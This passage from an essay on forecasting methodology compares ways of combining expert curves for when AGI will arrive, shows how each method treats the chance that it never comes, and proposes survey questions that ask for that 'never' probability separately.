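The method of combining forecasts matters even when every individual curve includes the chance that AGI never comes. For example, three forecasters might agree that AGI will take 25 years on average if it comes. D is certain that it will come, A gives a 20% chance that it never will, and a new forecaster, E, gives a 70% chance that it never will. The median date is 2043 for D and 2050 for A. E has no median date because E gives AGI less than a 50% chance of ever coming.

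| Method | Group's median date | Group's never share |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities at each date | 2057 | 30% |
| Average the dates at each probability | none | 70% |
| Average the dates, leaving out anyone who has none | 2046 | 0% |
| Take the median probability at each date | 2050 | 20% |

Averaging people's probabilities makes the group's probability that AGI will never come equal to the average of its members' probabilities that it never will. AI Impacts combined its fitted curves this way, so its method would have preserved people's probabilities of "never" if the curves had included any.

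If the members' dates are averaged at each probability level, the group's probability that AGI never comes equals that of its most doubtful member. E's probability that AGI will have arrived stays at or below 30%, so E's date for any higher level is infinite, which makes the average of the three dates infinite too.

Leaving out the people who have no date does the opposite and gives the group the same "never" share as its most confident member. Müller and Bostrom's averages have this flaw, though it had little effect at 50%, where few people ticked "never". In the three-person group, the average date for a 29% chance is 35 years away, because E doesn't reach 29% for 85 years. E has no date for a 31% chance and drops out, so the average falls to 11 years and the group, impossibly, reaches 31% before 29%.

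The median is the middle person's answer, so it doesn't reflect how strongly the others disagree. If E became certain that AGI will never come, the average never share would rise to 40%, but the median would stay at 20%. If A adopted D's view, the median never share would fall to zero, however sure E was.

Adamczewski also considers the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. It fails here because D's odds on "never" are zero, and one zero makes the whole product zero. It also fails for the survey answers, because many people gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. Adamczewski chooses the median, with very low confidence that it improves on averaging.

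Averaging the probabilities experts give to "never" lets a minority's doubts count, while taking the median protects against a few careless answers. The average is 30% whether everyone gives "never" a 30% chance or three in ten people are certain of it and the rest rule it out. Organizers can show the difference by publishing the full distribution of answers.

### A question that keeps "never" separate

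A survey can ask for the missing number directly. After defining AGI and telling respondents to include the effects of wars, bans and other disruptions, it could ask:

1. How likely is it that AGI will first exist (a) before 2100, (b) in 2100 or later, (c) never? Your answers must add up to 100%.
2. If AGI first exists before 2100, by what year is it 25%, 50% and 75% likely to exist?
3. Divide your answer to (c) among these reasons: AGI is impossible; a catastrophe permanently prevents it; a ban permanently prevents it; people give up on it for good; another reason.

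Forecaster A would answer the first question with 76%, 4% and 20%. Forecaster B, who is sure that AGI will come by 3100, would answer 76%, 24% and zero. Both would have given identical answers to LEAP's two questions. The third question would also distinguish A from forecaster C, who has the same curve but thinks that funding and interest will dry up.

Asking respondents to make their answers add up to 100% is a small demand. Müller and Bostrom did this in their online form for a question about the effects of superintelligence, with a running total that turned green at 100%.

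The wording would still need testing, especially for small probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which the institute asked about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Someone who writes 5% for "never" may similarly mean only that it is unlikely. Organizers could give each format to half of the panel and compare the never share between the two halves.
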